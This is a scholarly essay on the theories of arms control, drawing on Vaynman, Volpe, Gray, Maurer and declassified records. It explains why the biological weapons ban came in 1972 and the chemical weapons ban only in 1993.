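Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology, and cheap technologies tend to spread further. Integration makes inspection riskier because inspectors see more than they need to. An inspector checking that a civilian factory isn't secretly making armed drones might also learn about the weak points of other military drones, or about a power system that a foreign competitor would like to copy.

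To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since the industrial revolution. Some changed enough over time to count more than once, which gave 29 episodes. The list leaves out components and supporting technologies, such as semiconductors and electricity. Including them would have made the theory look stronger, because most are widely used and hard to sort into civilian and military, and no treaty limits them. Vaynman and Volpe thought this would be misleading, because states had little reason to limit these technologies anyway.

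| Type of technology | Expected prospects | Episodes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable, narrow use | Best | 2 | Agreements on long-range rockets after 1970 and on early space technology |
| Distinguishable, wide use | Modest | 16 | Many agreements, checked by intelligence alone or by restricted inspections |
| Hard to distinguish, narrow use | Modest | 6 | Agreements on chemical, nuclear and early biological technology; none on early firearms, early rockets or hypersonic vehicles |
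| Hard to distinguish, wide use | Worst | 5 | No agreements on cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles or space technology after 1970; the BWC is the exception |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last group a "dead zone" and expect artificial intelligence to fall into it.

The main example is anti-satellite weapons, on which the superpowers held three rounds of failed talks between 1978 and 1989. In the 1960s, American intelligence could usually work out what a Soviet satellite was for. During the 1970s spacecraft became more versatile, and one that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviet negotiators wanted any ban to cover the American space shuttle, which the United States regarded as civilian. Both countries' armed forces had also come to rely on satellites for much more than watching each other's missiles. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress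 that it couldn't verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might disclose information at "an unacceptable risk".

Vaynman and Volpe cite such failures against explanations based on military advantage, which don't easily explain why talks failed on weapons that both sides had reason to limit. But the low-value argument can also explain the failure of the anti-satellite talks. As armed forces came to depend on satellites, weapons that could destroy them became more valuable. The same integration made inspection more dangerous, so the failure of the talks doesn't show which change was responsible.

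Nuclear technology better separates the effects of military value and verification. Vaynman and Volpe class it as narrow in use, despite its enormous importance, because it serves few purposes and is usually kept separate from other forces and industries. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accepted inspections of their civilian plants. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial nuclear secrets, but they did not mention any risk to the country's other defences. This fits the theory well, but the treaty did not require the superpowers to give up any of their own weapons, so it is weak evidence about whether rivals will limit something their war plans depend on.

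The overall results are less decisive than 29 episodes might suggest. For 22 of them, the theory predicts "modest prospects", which is compatible with either success or failure. Vaynman and Volpe count the failure to limit early rockets as consistent with the theory, along with the successes on chemical and nuclear technology. The theory makes sharp predictions only for the best and worst groups, which together contain seven episodes, and one of those is an exception. Vaynman and Volpe claim only that technology makes agreement easier or harder when other things are equal.

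### What the verification argument concedes about value

The verification argument leads to nearly the same conclusion as the weak form of the low-value argument. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a more valuable weapon needs closer monitoring, and closer monitoring is more likely to expose other secrets. Other things being equal, rivals should therefore agree less often on valuable weapons.

Civilian value matters too. Coe and Vaynman point out that the interwar powers could have made their armies easier to monitor by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Nobody would then have had to distinguish military trucks from commercial ones, but the cost to the economy could easily have outweighed the benefit.

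If the strong form of the low-value argument is right, rivals will refuse to limit a valuable weapon even when it is easy to monitor. Coe and Vaynman expect a deal in that case, and the battleship treaties support them. The two arguments also differ over a weapon that seems nearly useless but is hard to monitor, and here the BWC supports the low-value argument. By Vaynman and Volpe's criteria, a ban on biological weapons should have been close to impossible in 1972, because the technology's military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart and it was becoming widespread in civilian life.

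Vaynman and Volpe accept that other factors mattered. The United States saw little military benefit in biological weapons, had already decided to end its own programme, and assumed that the Soviet Union would have few incentives to cheat. In the worked example, this amounts to believing that the gain from arming is about 4 or less, so a deal needs no monitoring. The Soviet government valued the weapons much more highly and invested heavily in them. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that the United States might never have accepted the treaty if it had understood this.

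## The case that shared danger and political relations decide

In Coe and Vaynman's model, rivals limit arms to save money. The American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave a more urgent reason in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Some weapons can start a war neither side wants, so even bitter enemies share an interest in limiting them. Colin Gray thought enemies couldn't act on that interest until they had largely stopped being enemies.

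### Weapons that reward striking first

Suppose two rivals each have 100 missiles in fixed silos. Each missile carries three warheads, and destroying a silo takes two. The side that fires first needs 200 warheads to destroy all the other's missiles. It can send them on 67 of its own missiles and keep 33 in reserve, while the side that waits may have none left. In a crisis, each government has a reason to fire first, even if it would much rather have peace, and each knows the other has the same reason. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, calls this the "use them or lose them" dilemma.

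If each missile carried only one warhead, an attacker that fired all 100 of its missiles would destroy at most 50 of the other side's and have nothing in reserve. Putting the missiles on submarines removes almost all of the incentive to strike first, as long as the other side can't find the submarines.

The danger depends on how much a government gains by attacking first. Suppose the loss is 0 from peace, 100 from suffering an attack, and 20 from attacking first, because some enemy bombers survive to retaliate. A government that expects an attack with probability p loses 100p on average by waiting, so attacking first looks better once p is above 0.2. If submarines let the enemy retaliate at almost full strength, the loss from attacking first might be 95, and p would have to be above 0.95. Arms control of this kind is meant to raise that threshold.

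By this reasoning, a weapon can be central to a country's war plans and still be a good candidate for limits. The silo-based missiles are very valuable to whichever side fires first, so both sides should want fewer of them. By the same reasoning, both should keep their missile submarines, which may be just as important. This partly answers governments that believe their weapons prevent war, since they can keep the weapons that deter an attack and limit the ones that make striking first tempting.

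Maurer notes that some scholars deny that weapons divide into stabilising and destabilising kinds. Others think nuclear weapons make war between great powers so unlikely that the exact mix of weapons hardly matters.

### Advantage and control over other states

If the superpowers signed treaties mainly to make a first strike less tempting, the treaties should have covered more than they did. The 1972 agreements on missile launchers and missile defences fit Schelling's theory well. But *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) recounts that by 1985 he was complaining that arms control had "gone off the tracks". Negotiators had argued over numbers of weapons while the two sides went on improving accuracy, speed of delivery and the number of warheads they could aim at each target.

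The historian Cameron explains this partly by Washington's promise to use nuclear weapons in defence of Western Europe. Washington feared that the promise would no longer seem credible once the Soviet Union had as many missiles as the United States. Better missiles helped to reassure the allies, even though Schelling thought such improvements made a first strike more tempting.

Governments also wanted treaties to leave them ahead. According to Maurer, American leaders privately judged proposals by which side would gain more. In a memo of May 1969, Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, hoped for an agreement that would preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". Congress seemed unwilling to fund a large American missile defence system, so some Pentagon officials came to favour what became the ABM Treaty as a way to hold the Soviet Union to the same level.

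Two rivals can't both come out ahead on the same measure, so Maurer has to explain why the other side would sign. It might be tricked, or its leader might accept poor terms to gain popularity at home. The two sides may also gain in different ways. The Washington naval treaty allowed the United States ten tons of battleship for every six of Japan's, but it also stopped the Americans from fortifying their bases in the western Pacific, which left Japan stronger there. Finally, each government may expect the future to favour it. In any of these cases, rivals could limit a central weapon even if they thought it useful and had little fear of war. Most of this evidence comes from American records, though, and Maurer describes what we know of Soviet motives as limited and mixed.

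Cameron sees joint control over other countries as another motive for the treaties of the 1960s. The Soviet Union feared that a nuclear-armed West Germany might try to undo Germany's division, and Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, thought Moscow might treat a West German nuclear force as grounds for war. The 1963 test ban made it much harder for a signatory without nuclear weapons to develop them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty applied the same idea more widely, when the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought as many as seven countries besides West Germany could soon acquire nuclear weapons. A war between any of them might draw in the superpowers, and a nuclear-armed ally would be harder to control.

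Historians still dispute whether West Germany wanted the bomb, but Cameron's argument depends only on Moscow and Washington having taken the possibility seriously. The shared danger seems to have been real. However, these treaties restricted other states more than the superpowers, so they are weak evidence of whether rivals will give up central weapons of their own. McNamara even told the Senate that the test ban could increase American nuclear superiority, because the United States was better at the underground tests that the treaty allowed.

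### Hostility as the obstacle

Gray developed his argument in *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992). He argued that states arm because they have political quarrels, and that the hostility that makes an agreement desirable also prevents states from reaching one. Once the quarrel fades, agreement becomes easy but no longer matters much.

Dodge (2026) restates this view in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, published in August by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute. She writes that countries hostile to the United States will not accept meaningful limits on capabilities that are "useful for advancing their priority interests". In the foreword, the strategist Keith Payne refers more narrowly to capabilities that such states consider "critical to their political goals". Payne's wording leaves room for deals on weapons that are useful but not essential,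 most of which Dodge's wording rules out.

In either wording, the claim resembles the strong form of the low-value argument with a condition attached. Rivals will agree only on weapons that matter little until hostility eases, when they may give up important ones too. Dodge says this happened with the INF Treaty, which she attributes to the change in political relations under the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

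She also describes the naval talks between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Britain wanted to slow a costly race in battleships. Germany wanted to challenge British power at sea, and according to a study she quotes, it kept the talks going mainly to avoid a preventive attack until its fleet was strong enough. The talks failed even though battleships were easy to count, which is evidence against the view that easy verification is enough. The failure also fits the low-value argument, because both sides thought battleships were extremely important.

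Much of the rest of Dodge's evidence is about whether negotiating improves relations, which is a separate question. Supporters of New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian strategic weapons, said that it would, but Russia seized Ukrainian territory in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. That is a good reason to doubt that treaties make hostile countries friendly, but it doesn't show that such countries are unable to reach agreements.

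Part of Dodge's own account suggests that at least one side accepted limits on something important. She complains that arms control led the United States to give up valuable capabilities, including missile defences, while the Soviet Union was still hostile. She explains this by arguing that democracies are readier to make concessions and keep their promises, so the rule that states refuse meaningful limits applies mainly to their opponents. She also thinks that President Reagan's 1986 decision to stop observing the SALT limits helped bring about the INF Treaty, which suggests that pressure played a part as well as friendlier relations.

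Gray's paradox is also difficult to test. A defender can blame failed talks on hostility, and can explain successful ones by saying either that relations had already improved or that the treaty was unimportant. To avoid circular reasoning, we need evidence of what each government thought of the other before it signed, just as testing the low-value argument requires evidence from before the signing of what the weapon was worth.

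Gray and the founders of arms control theory disagree less than they seem to. Hedley Bull, whom Maurer groups with Schelling and Halperin, wrote in a passage Dodge quotes that technical questions were "of minor importance" unless the political conditions for agreement existed. The harder question is what those conditions are and whether they include an end to hostility.

### Political upheaval as an opening

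In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) argues that shared danger and political relations do not decide whether adversaries cooperate. Adversaries can reach agreement while they still distrust each other, provided something makes them less sure of what the other side will do. Changes of leadership and public unrest often have this effect. A new leader may turn out no friendlier than the last, but the possibility of change can be enough to make a deal worth trying.

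To test this, Vaynman compiled a dataset of about 225 agreements made since 1713, including arms limits, demilitarised zones and treaties ending wars. Her statistical models also include pairs of states that made no agreement. She measures upheaval by changes of leader or cabinet and by strikes, riots and demonstrations. She then examines four agreements in detail: the INF Treaty, the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, the 1999 Lahore Declaration between India and Pakistan, and the 2015 Iran nuclear deal.

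Both kinds of upheaval make agreement more likely, even after allowing for other influences. Vaynman (2014) had already found this in the doctoral dissertation that preceded the book. The amount of monitoring in an agreement depends on the states' earlier relations. States that had been cooperating informally tend to "hedge" by writing down their understanding and adding light monitoring, such as reports on their own forces. States that had expected each other to cheat sometimes risk a deal, but only with intrusive inspections.

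Suppose a deal is worth 10 if the rival keeps it. If the rival cheats, the loss is 20 without monitoring, 8 with light monitoring and 3 with intrusive monitoring. Light monitoring itself reduces the payoff by 1.5, and intrusive monitoring reduces it by 3, partly because intrusive monitoring exposes secrets. Not cooperating is worth 0.

| Chance that the rival will cheat | No monitoring | Light monitoring | Intrusive monitoring | Best choice |
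|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 6.7 | 5.7 | Informal cooperation |
| 25% | 2.5 | 4 | 3.75 | Lightly monitored agreement |
| 50% | −5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Intrusively monitored agreement |
| 90% | −17 | −7.7 | −4.7 | No cooperation |

These figures are only illustrative, but they match the pattern Vaynman describes. A government that moves from 10 to 25 per cent has become more suspicious, and one that moves from 90 to 50 per cent has become less so. Each now has a new reason to sign a formal agreement, though the second still thinks its rival is as likely to cheat as not.

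The INF Treaty is Vaynman's main example of taking a risk. In September 1987, three months before the signing, Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate. Soviet advisers had noted that the Iran–Contra scandal and losses in the 1986 elections had weakened Reagan at home. Vaynman has less direct evidence of how Soviet leaders interpreted this, and partly infers that they wondered whether American policy might change.

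Dodge's explanation also fits the treaty, because Gorbachev's arrival both made Soviet intentions less certain and improved relations. The wider statistical pattern is harder to reconcile with Gray's view, since upheaval seems to help states reach agreements on average even when nobody knows which way policy will turn. But Vaynman deliberately leaves aside whether arms control does any good, so her findings don't refute Gray's charge that the agreements enemies can reach are unimportant. Her dataset also includes terms that victors imposed on defeated enemies and agreements between states with fairly good relations. Political change can also destroy agreements, as it did the naval treaties in the 1930s.

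### What each position predicts

The table compares the strong form of the low-value argument with the verification argument and the political one. The political argument has two rows because Schelling and Halperin expected more cooperation between enemies than Gray did. Some entries are inferences from an argument's logic, since its supporters didn't discuss every kind of weapon.

| Position | Central weapon | Marginal weapon | Weapon that is hard to monitor |
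|---|---|---|---|
| Low-value argument, strong form | No agreement | Agreement possible | Possible only if the weapon is marginal |
| Verification argument | Agreement if each side can check without learning too much | Agreement likely, because it needs little checking | Agreement unlikely unless cheating would bring little gain |
| Shared danger (Schelling and Halperin) | Agreement if the weapon could start an unwanted war | Little reason to negotiate unless the weapon adds to the risk of war | Agreement if undetected cheating would not make a first strike possible |
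| Political relations (Gray) | No agreement until hostility eases | Agreement possible at any time, but unimportant | No useful agreement between enemies; less need to check once hostility eases |

Vaynman's position combines parts of several rows. She would expect enemies to limit a central weapon during political upheaval if they can agree on enough inspection.

Agreements on marginal weapons do little to settle the argument, because every explanation allows for them. Agreements that limited central weapons while the rivals were still hostile are much more informative, because there should be none if either Gray or the strong form of the low-value argument is right. Even then, it can be hard to choose between the other two explanations, verification and shared danger. The interwar battleship treaties fit the verification argument, but Maurer reads the Washington treaty's limits on battleships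 and Pacific bases as an attempt to make attack harder, so that treaty can also support the shared-danger argument.

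## Why biological weapons were banned in 1972 and chemical weapons only in 1993

Biological and chemical weapons are the closest thing in the Cold War record to a controlled comparison. The same governments negotiated over both in the same Geneva committee, and the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already prohibited the use of both in war. Yet they agreed to abolish biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons only in 1993.

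Hostility between the blocs can't explain why biological weapons were banned first, because the blocs were just as hostile in 1972 when they discussed chemical weapons. The verification argument predicts that chemical weapons would be banned first. Both kinds of weapon are hard to tell from civilian products, but biological weapons are easier to hide, because a modest laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of germs, whereas an army needs thousands of tons of gas. The low-value argument predicts the right order if governments thought biological weapons were the less useful of the two before they agreed to ban them. Declassified records make it possible to check this for the United States.

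### Britain's proposal to treat them separately

The Geneva Protocol banned only the use of chemical and biological weapons. Its members could still make and store them, and many, including Britain, France and the Soviet Union, reserved the right to retaliate if another country broke the ban. The United States had signed the Protocol but not ratified it.

In August 1968 British diplomats in Geneva proposed a convention on biological weapons alone. Their reasoning was close to the low-value argument. They thought states were unlikely to stop making and storing chemical weapons until someone devised adequate verification. They saw biological weapons differently because nobody had established that any state had used them and people found them even more abhorrent than gas. The British admitted that neither ban could be verified in the usual sense, but said the choice for biological weapons was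 between new obligations and doing nothing. Britain itself had little to lose. *Is a Biological Weapons Arms Race on the Horizon?* (Cross and Carus, 2025) lists it with France and the United States among the countries that gave up biological weapons and relied on nuclear ones for deterrence.

Britain presented a full draft in July 1969. It banned producing, possessing or using biological weapons, as well as research aimed at making them, and provided for suspected violations to be investigated through the United Nations. Many delegations disliked treating biological and chemical weapons separately. The Soviet Union argued that all states should first join the Geneva Protocol, and in September it offered a draft that banned both kinds of weapons and relied on each state to police itself.

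### The review of 1969

Melvin Laird, the American defence secretary, asked for a review of the country's chemical and biological programmes on 30 April 1969 because he expected criticism of them to grow. Thousands of sheep had died the year before near the army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, after a nerve gas test, and American troops were using tear gas in Vietnam. CBW Events, a chronology of the period, quotes a New York Times editorial from that April complaining that since 1964 nobody had been able to work out what the government was spending on these weapons. Mauroni (2014), in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, a collection of the main documents, calls the reasons for the review "largely political, not pragmatic".

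Henry Kissinger ordered the study on 28 May in National Security Study Memorandum 59 (NSSM 59). He asked officials to examine the foreign threat, the usefulness of chemical and biological weapons, the circumstances in which the United States might use them, testing, stockpiles and arms control. Staff of the National Security Council, the president's committee on defence and foreign policy, found "no comprehensive or coherent national policy" on either type of weapon.

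The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group answered on 10 November in *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents*. The table applies the five indicators of military value to the American biological and chemical programmes, using the group's figures and the minutes of two meetings that Mauroni reprints.

| Indicator | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $36.4 million, about four-fifths of it for research | $172 million, including tear gas and herbicides |
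| Stocks | Pounds rather than tons; eight aircraft spray devices | About 30,000 tons, of which 13,000 were old mustard gas |
| Place in war plans | Retaliation, and possibly landings on defended coasts | Deterrence and retaliation, with stocks in West Germany |
| Military resistance to losing them | Strong at first, then weak | Strong |
| Substitutes | Nuclear and chemical weapons | Disputed, since a nuclear reply might be too drastic |

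Total spending exaggerates the contrast between the two programs, because tear gas, herbicides and the equipment for them accounted for $67 million of the chemical budget. On research and testing alone, the government was spending about half as much on biological weapons as on chemical ones ($29.4 million against $58 million), a large amount for weapons it supposedly considered useless. But biological research had fallen from a peak of $39 million in 1964, well before anyone proposed a treaty. The difference in stockpiles is stronger evidence of the contrast, even though a pound of anthrax can kill many more people than a pound of nerve gas.

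### What officials said the weapons were worth

Only the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who led the armed services, wanted to keep a full biological arsenal. Their representative, Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, told a review group chaired by Kissinger on 30 October that germs would be "highly effective on a civilian population". As a military use, he suggested that American forces could attack an island with a disease that would give people there a high fever within two to four days and keep them ill for a week or more. Vincent McRae, from the White House science office, answered that there was little data on how well this would work even on an island. He thought commanders would probably choose biological weapons only in rare circumstances, because of the incubation period and the uncertain effects on people.

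General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, presented their case to President Nixon on 18 November. He said the biological programme's "major value is deterrence" and that keeping it cost little. The plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could start production in 30 days, but if the government closed it, reopening would take two or three years. Later in the meeting, Wheeler conceded most of this case. He said, "We don't feel as strongly about BW as about CW," and asked for a minimal defensive research programme.

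Laird disagreed with Wheeler about deterrence, telling the meeting that "BW does not have a deterrent quality." He also had a tactical reason for giving up biological weapons. He thought the United States needed chemical weapons to deter a Soviet gas attack, but people who opposed biological warfare tended to turn against chemical warfare too. Separating the two would make chemical weapons easier to defend in Congress.

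The State Department sided with Laird. Ronald Spiers, its official in charge of political-military affairs, could imagine using biological weapons first, "almost as a strategic weapon", but he expected the United States to be using nuclear weapons by then. Kissinger asked why the country would need both. Vannoy replied that it depended on how much destruction was wanted, and gave Western Europe as an example. Kissinger then asked whether an epidemic there might spread to the East.

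Nixon's scientific advisers were the most dismissive of biological weapons' military value. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) describes a memorandum of 22 October in which Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, endorsed an outside panel's recommendation to renounce all offensive biological warfare and destroy the stocks. At the November meeting DuBridge said that "the military retaliatory value of BW is not great". The first victims might take two weeks to fall ill, and American retaliation would need another two weeks to work. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had sent his former colleague Kissinger papers making a similar case.

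These private conversations took place before there was a treaty to justify, and they support the low-value argument fairly well. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs recommended keeping only defensive research, and the Chiefs did not object strongly. Officials also admitted how little they knew. Nixon began the meeting by calling the subject one "about which we have little real knowledge", and the CIA could say almost nothing with confidence about Soviet biological weapons.

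Kissinger sent out the decision on 25 November in an order the State Department has published as *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969). The United States would renounce all biological warfare, destroy its stocks, limit its biological programme to defence and support the principles of the British draft. It would keep its chemical weapons to deter others and to retaliate, but would not use them first. Toxins, poisons made by living things, did not fit clearly into either category, and Nixon renounced them as well in February 1970.

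### Were the weapons useless?

Nixon told the public that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", which is a reason to fear them rather than to doubt that they work. Field trials in the 1960s suggested that they would work. In 1965 American aircraft released live bacteria that cause tularaemia and Q fever over the Pacific near Johnston Island, upwind of boats carrying caged monkeys. In a 1968 trial at Eniwetok Atoll, a jet sprayed a toxin that causes severe food poisoning. The testers calculated that a single weapon could cover about 2,400 square kilometres and make 30 per cent of unprotected people there ill.

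Officials knew about such results. One told the October meeting that American experiments had shown germs to be extremely effective in any air-conditioned building. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group noted that the tests so far suggested commanders could control the effects of biological weapons in anything short of a strategic attack, which is hard to reconcile with Nixon's public explanation. In 1964 a retired general who had run the army's programme claimed that spreading brucellosis over the Soviet Union could stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, a review of a book on the programme, says the programme had "finally reached fruition after 25 years of effort" just when Nixon ended it.

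The stockpile Nixon gave up was small but not harmless. It included more than 200 pounds of anthrax, according to Wampler, and the CIA secretly kept 100 grams of it and several other germs and toxins, in breach of the president's order. Vannoy said the United States had no militarily significant quantity of lethal agents. Its main asset was the plant at Pine Bluff, and by closing it Nixon gave up the ability to produce far more of them within weeks.

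Americans thought biological weapons would work, but the weapons had low military value because the United States had substitutes. Its nuclear weapons could already destroy Soviet cities within half an hour, with no incubation period. On a battlefield, where speed mattered most, chemical weapons were better because they acted faster.

Mauroni calls the nuclear explanation popular but insufficient, because it is doubtful that a president would have answered a Soviet biological attack on American troops with nuclear weapons. This is a good objection, and Wheeler had raised a version of it himself. But the United States was keeping its chemical weapons, and DuBridge told the November meeting that he would rather use those than nuclear ones, so the gap in deterrence was smaller than Mauroni's objection suggests.

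A nuclear power also had a reason to ban biological weapons that depends on their being effective. Kissinger asked the October meeting whether a country could acquire them before it could acquire nuclear weapons, and everyone agreed that it could. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group reported that even a state with a limited industrial base could make crude ones, and that this need not be expensive. A superpower with nuclear weapons gains little from biological ones, but a poor country might use them to threaten a superpower, and a ban would help to keep such countries from acquiring them. If so, the low-value argument holds for the United States, but Americans wanted the treaty partly because the weapons might be worth a lot to other countries.

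The documents show that officials understood this point, but not how much it influenced Nixon, who did not mention it in his public statement. The premise that states turn to biological weapons as a substitute for nuclear ones may also be wrong. Cross and Carus say that research on the spread of weapons does not support it.

The publicity was attractive to Nixon. He announced the decision at Fort Detrick, the centre of the programme, and the next day had Kissinger remind the White House staff that President Johnson couldn't have achieved it. Because the weapons had little military value, Nixon could gain a reputation as a peacemaker without giving up much.

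### Biological weapons today

Cross and Carus argue that doubts about usefulness explain the rarity of biological weapons better than any taboo does. They count only about two dozen states that have had programmes since 1900. Most of these programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon. Only the United States and the Soviet Union are known to have developed the ability to spread germs on a large scale, and only Japan, in China during the Second World War, has done so. States are "more than willing", they write, to outlaw weapons that seem useless, especially if they gain diplomatic standing by doing it, which fairly describes the United States in 1969.

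They think biological weapons are more useful for killing individuals or for sabotage, when a government wants to deny responsibility. They also doubt that advances in biotechnology and artificial intelligence will make states want the weapons more, because a programme still needs a large organisation and repeated real-world testing.

Part of Cross and Carus's case rests on the weak inference that states would have used biological weapons more often if they had seen much military value in them. The same reasoning would imply that nuclear weapons have had no military value since 1945, when they were last used in war. Cross and Carus's own count of offensive biological programmes also raises a difficulty, because it peaked at ten in the late 1970s, after the BWC had come into force. Ten governments apparently thought the weapons worth some effort, if only for small covert attacks. Cross and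 Carus treat the Soviet programme as an exception, but it employed tens of thousands of people, which makes it a large exception to the argument that the weapons had little value.

### A treaty without inspections

Everyone involved in the American review knew that a biological ban would be hard to verify. Vannoy said that without on-site inspection the United States had "zero capability" to tell whether another country could produce the weapons, and the CIA's representative agreed. In November 1969 no agency wanted to accept the British draft as it stood. Kissinger recommended supporting it only in principle until questions such as verification were settled.

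Inspectors would have had to judge intent, which is harder than counting weapons. The final treaty bans biological agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful or protective justification, so the same anthrax culture may be legal or illegal depending on its owner's purpose. Vannoy told the October meeting that the United States needed offensive weapons to test its defences, and Nixon's order accordingly allowed research into the offensive uses of germs where defence required it. An inspector who found such work in a Soviet laboratory could not easily have told whether it broke the treaty, and Soviet inspectors at Fort Detrick would have had the same problem.

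The Soviet Union opposed intrusive inspection. In March 1971 it stopped insisting on a single ban on chemical and biological weapons and proposed a draft treaty covering only biological weapons and toxins. That August the superpowers submitted identical texts, which dropped the investigations that Britain had wanted the UN secretary-general to carry out. Under the resulting convention, a state that suspected a violation could complain to the Security Council, where the United States, the Soviet Union or any other permanent member could veto an investigation.

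The United States accepted an unverifiable ban on biological weapons mainly because it had already decided to give them up. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group had observed that once the country limited itself to research, an unverifiable treaty would leave it in no more danger than no treaty. The United States would gain if the Soviet Union complied. If the Soviet Union cheated, the United States would face the same biological weapons it would have faced without a treaty, and it would still have its nuclear weapons. The group worried mainly that accepting one unverifiable treaty would make it harder to refuse the next.

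This reasoning only works for a weapon that a state is willing to give up alone, as Nixon did in 1969 when he renounced biological weapons without asking for anything in return. The BWC is therefore strong evidence that low military value can make inspections seem unnecessary, but weaker evidence about bargaining between rivals than its use as the standard example suggests. The Soviet Union had not made the same calculation and kept its secret programme going.

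### Why gas took longer

The argument for keeping chemical weapons was that the Soviet Union had them. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group believed that Soviet plans for a general nuclear war called for about a third of the warheads on ground-launched tactical missiles and rockets to be chemical. Wheeler told Nixon that no country had ever started using gas against an enemy that also had it. The First World War is a doubtful case, but his other examples, Italy in Africa and Egypt in Yemen, fit. The ability to retaliate in kind would also force the attacker, like the defender, to fight in protective clothing.

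Chemical weapons also had bargaining value. The group warned that destroying the American stocks unilaterally would remove a major lever for obtaining "sound and effective arms control measures". Nobody made that point about the biological stocks. The United States also faced little outside pressure to give up its chemical weapons. Elliot Richardson, the State Department's second-ranking official, told the November meeting that no significant international movement wanted it to do so.

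The signatories of the BWC promised to keep negotiating about chemical weapons. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* lists a letter in which even Laird, who had worked to save the chemical deterrent, later recommended a treaty against producing or transferring lethal chemicals for weapons. Verification was the obstacle. The State Department's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976* describes an idea that American officials studied, in which a national committee would check its own country's industry, but such a committee could hardly reassure a rival. The superpowers held direct talks from 1977 to 1980 without agreeing on inspections, and the talks lapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

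Meanwhile the American arsenal aged. A law of November 1969 cut off money for new delivery systems and for most open-air tests. The army was counting on binary munitions, which would be much safer to store and move because they carry two fairly harmless chemicals in separate compartments and mix them into nerve gas after firing. In 1969 officials expected to have them in 1974 at the earliest, but Congress resisted for years, and production began only in December 1987.

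Binary weapons would also have made a ban harder to verify, because inspectors would have had fewer special poison-gas plants to inspect. An ordinary chemical company could make the ingredients, which the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group counted as an advantage because the government would not need special plants.

### From refusal to inspection, 1984–1993

In April 1984 Vice President George H. W. Bush presented an American draft treaty in Geneva. It would have let inspectors visit suspicious government sites at short notice, and host governments could not have refused. The Soviet Union rejected this as spying, and some observers suspected that Washington had written the proposal to be rejected while it sought money from Congress for binary weapons.

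The Soviet position changed in 1987. In April Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union had stopped making chemical weapons. In August Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze accepted mandatory challenge inspections, and in October the Soviet military showed foreign diplomats its chemical munitions at a base at Shikhany on the Volga. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange data on their stocks and to visit each other's sites.

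On 1 June 1990 Bush, by now president, and Gorbachev signed an agreement to stop producing chemical weapons and begin destroying their stocks. Each side was to cut its stock to 5,000 tons by the end of 2002, with inspectors observing the destruction. The agreement never came into force, partly because the multilateral CWC superseded it. In May 1991 Bush promised to destroy the whole American stockpile and to give up the right to retaliate with chemical weapons once the CWC took effect. Negotiators finished the text of the CWC in September 1992, and states began signing it in January 1993.

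Unlike the BWC, the CWC provides for inspections. Members declare their weapons, production plants and many civilian chemical facilities, and an international organisation in The Hague inspects them. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of a site in another member's territory. The host must admit the inspectors but may cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over which rooms they enter. The United States helped to write those protections. It had demanded unlimited access in 1984, but once the Soviet Union agreed to open its sites, American officials had to consider what foreign inspectors might see at their own. Because of this transparency–security trade-off, the United States backed away from its demand in 1991.

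### Falling value, better verification or easing rivalry

The order of events is hard to reconcile with the idea that chemical weapons were banned simply because their military value had fallen. When Shevardnadze accepted challenge inspections in August 1987, the United States was about to make new chemical weapons for the first time in 18 years, and it began production that December. The Reagan administration had spent years persuading Congress to fund these weapons, which it is unlikely to have done if it thought they had little military value.

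By 1991 the United States placed less value on chemical weapons. The army had removed its stocks from West Germany in 1990. In the 1991 Gulf War, American troops faced an Iraqi army that had used gas heavily against Iran in the 1980s, yet the United States planned to answer any chemical attack without using chemical weapons. But diplomacy caused some of this fall in value. Mauroni writes that Bush cancelled the offensive programme "in anticipation of a new global treaty". If the prospect of a ban made the weapons less worth keeping, their low value can't be the whole reason for the ban.

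Iraq's use of gas also changed the purpose of a treaty. In 1969 the Americans had thought mainly about deterring the Soviet Union. Twenty years later they worried more about regional powers for which gas was a cheap way to kill many people. Kissinger's group had had a similar worry about biological weapons. In both cases, the argument for a ban depended on the weapon's value to other countries.

The Americans had refused for two decades to give up chemical weapons without verification. Verification had not become much easier technically, since satellites still could not distinguish nerve gas production from pesticide production, and binary weapons made verification harder. But the Soviet Union let inspectors in, which gave negotiators and chemical companies a reason to work out the procedures. Several governments then ran trial inspections in their own factories.

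The easing of the Cold War rivalry seems to have contributed most to the 1993 ban. There is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders had come to doubt the usefulness of gas, so Gorbachev's wish for better relations better explains the Soviet concessions of 1987. After 1989, the Soviet retreat from Eastern Europe removed the main purpose of the American stockpile, which was to deter a gas attack on NATO troops in Germany. On this reading, the political change made inspection possible and only later lowered the weapons' military value.

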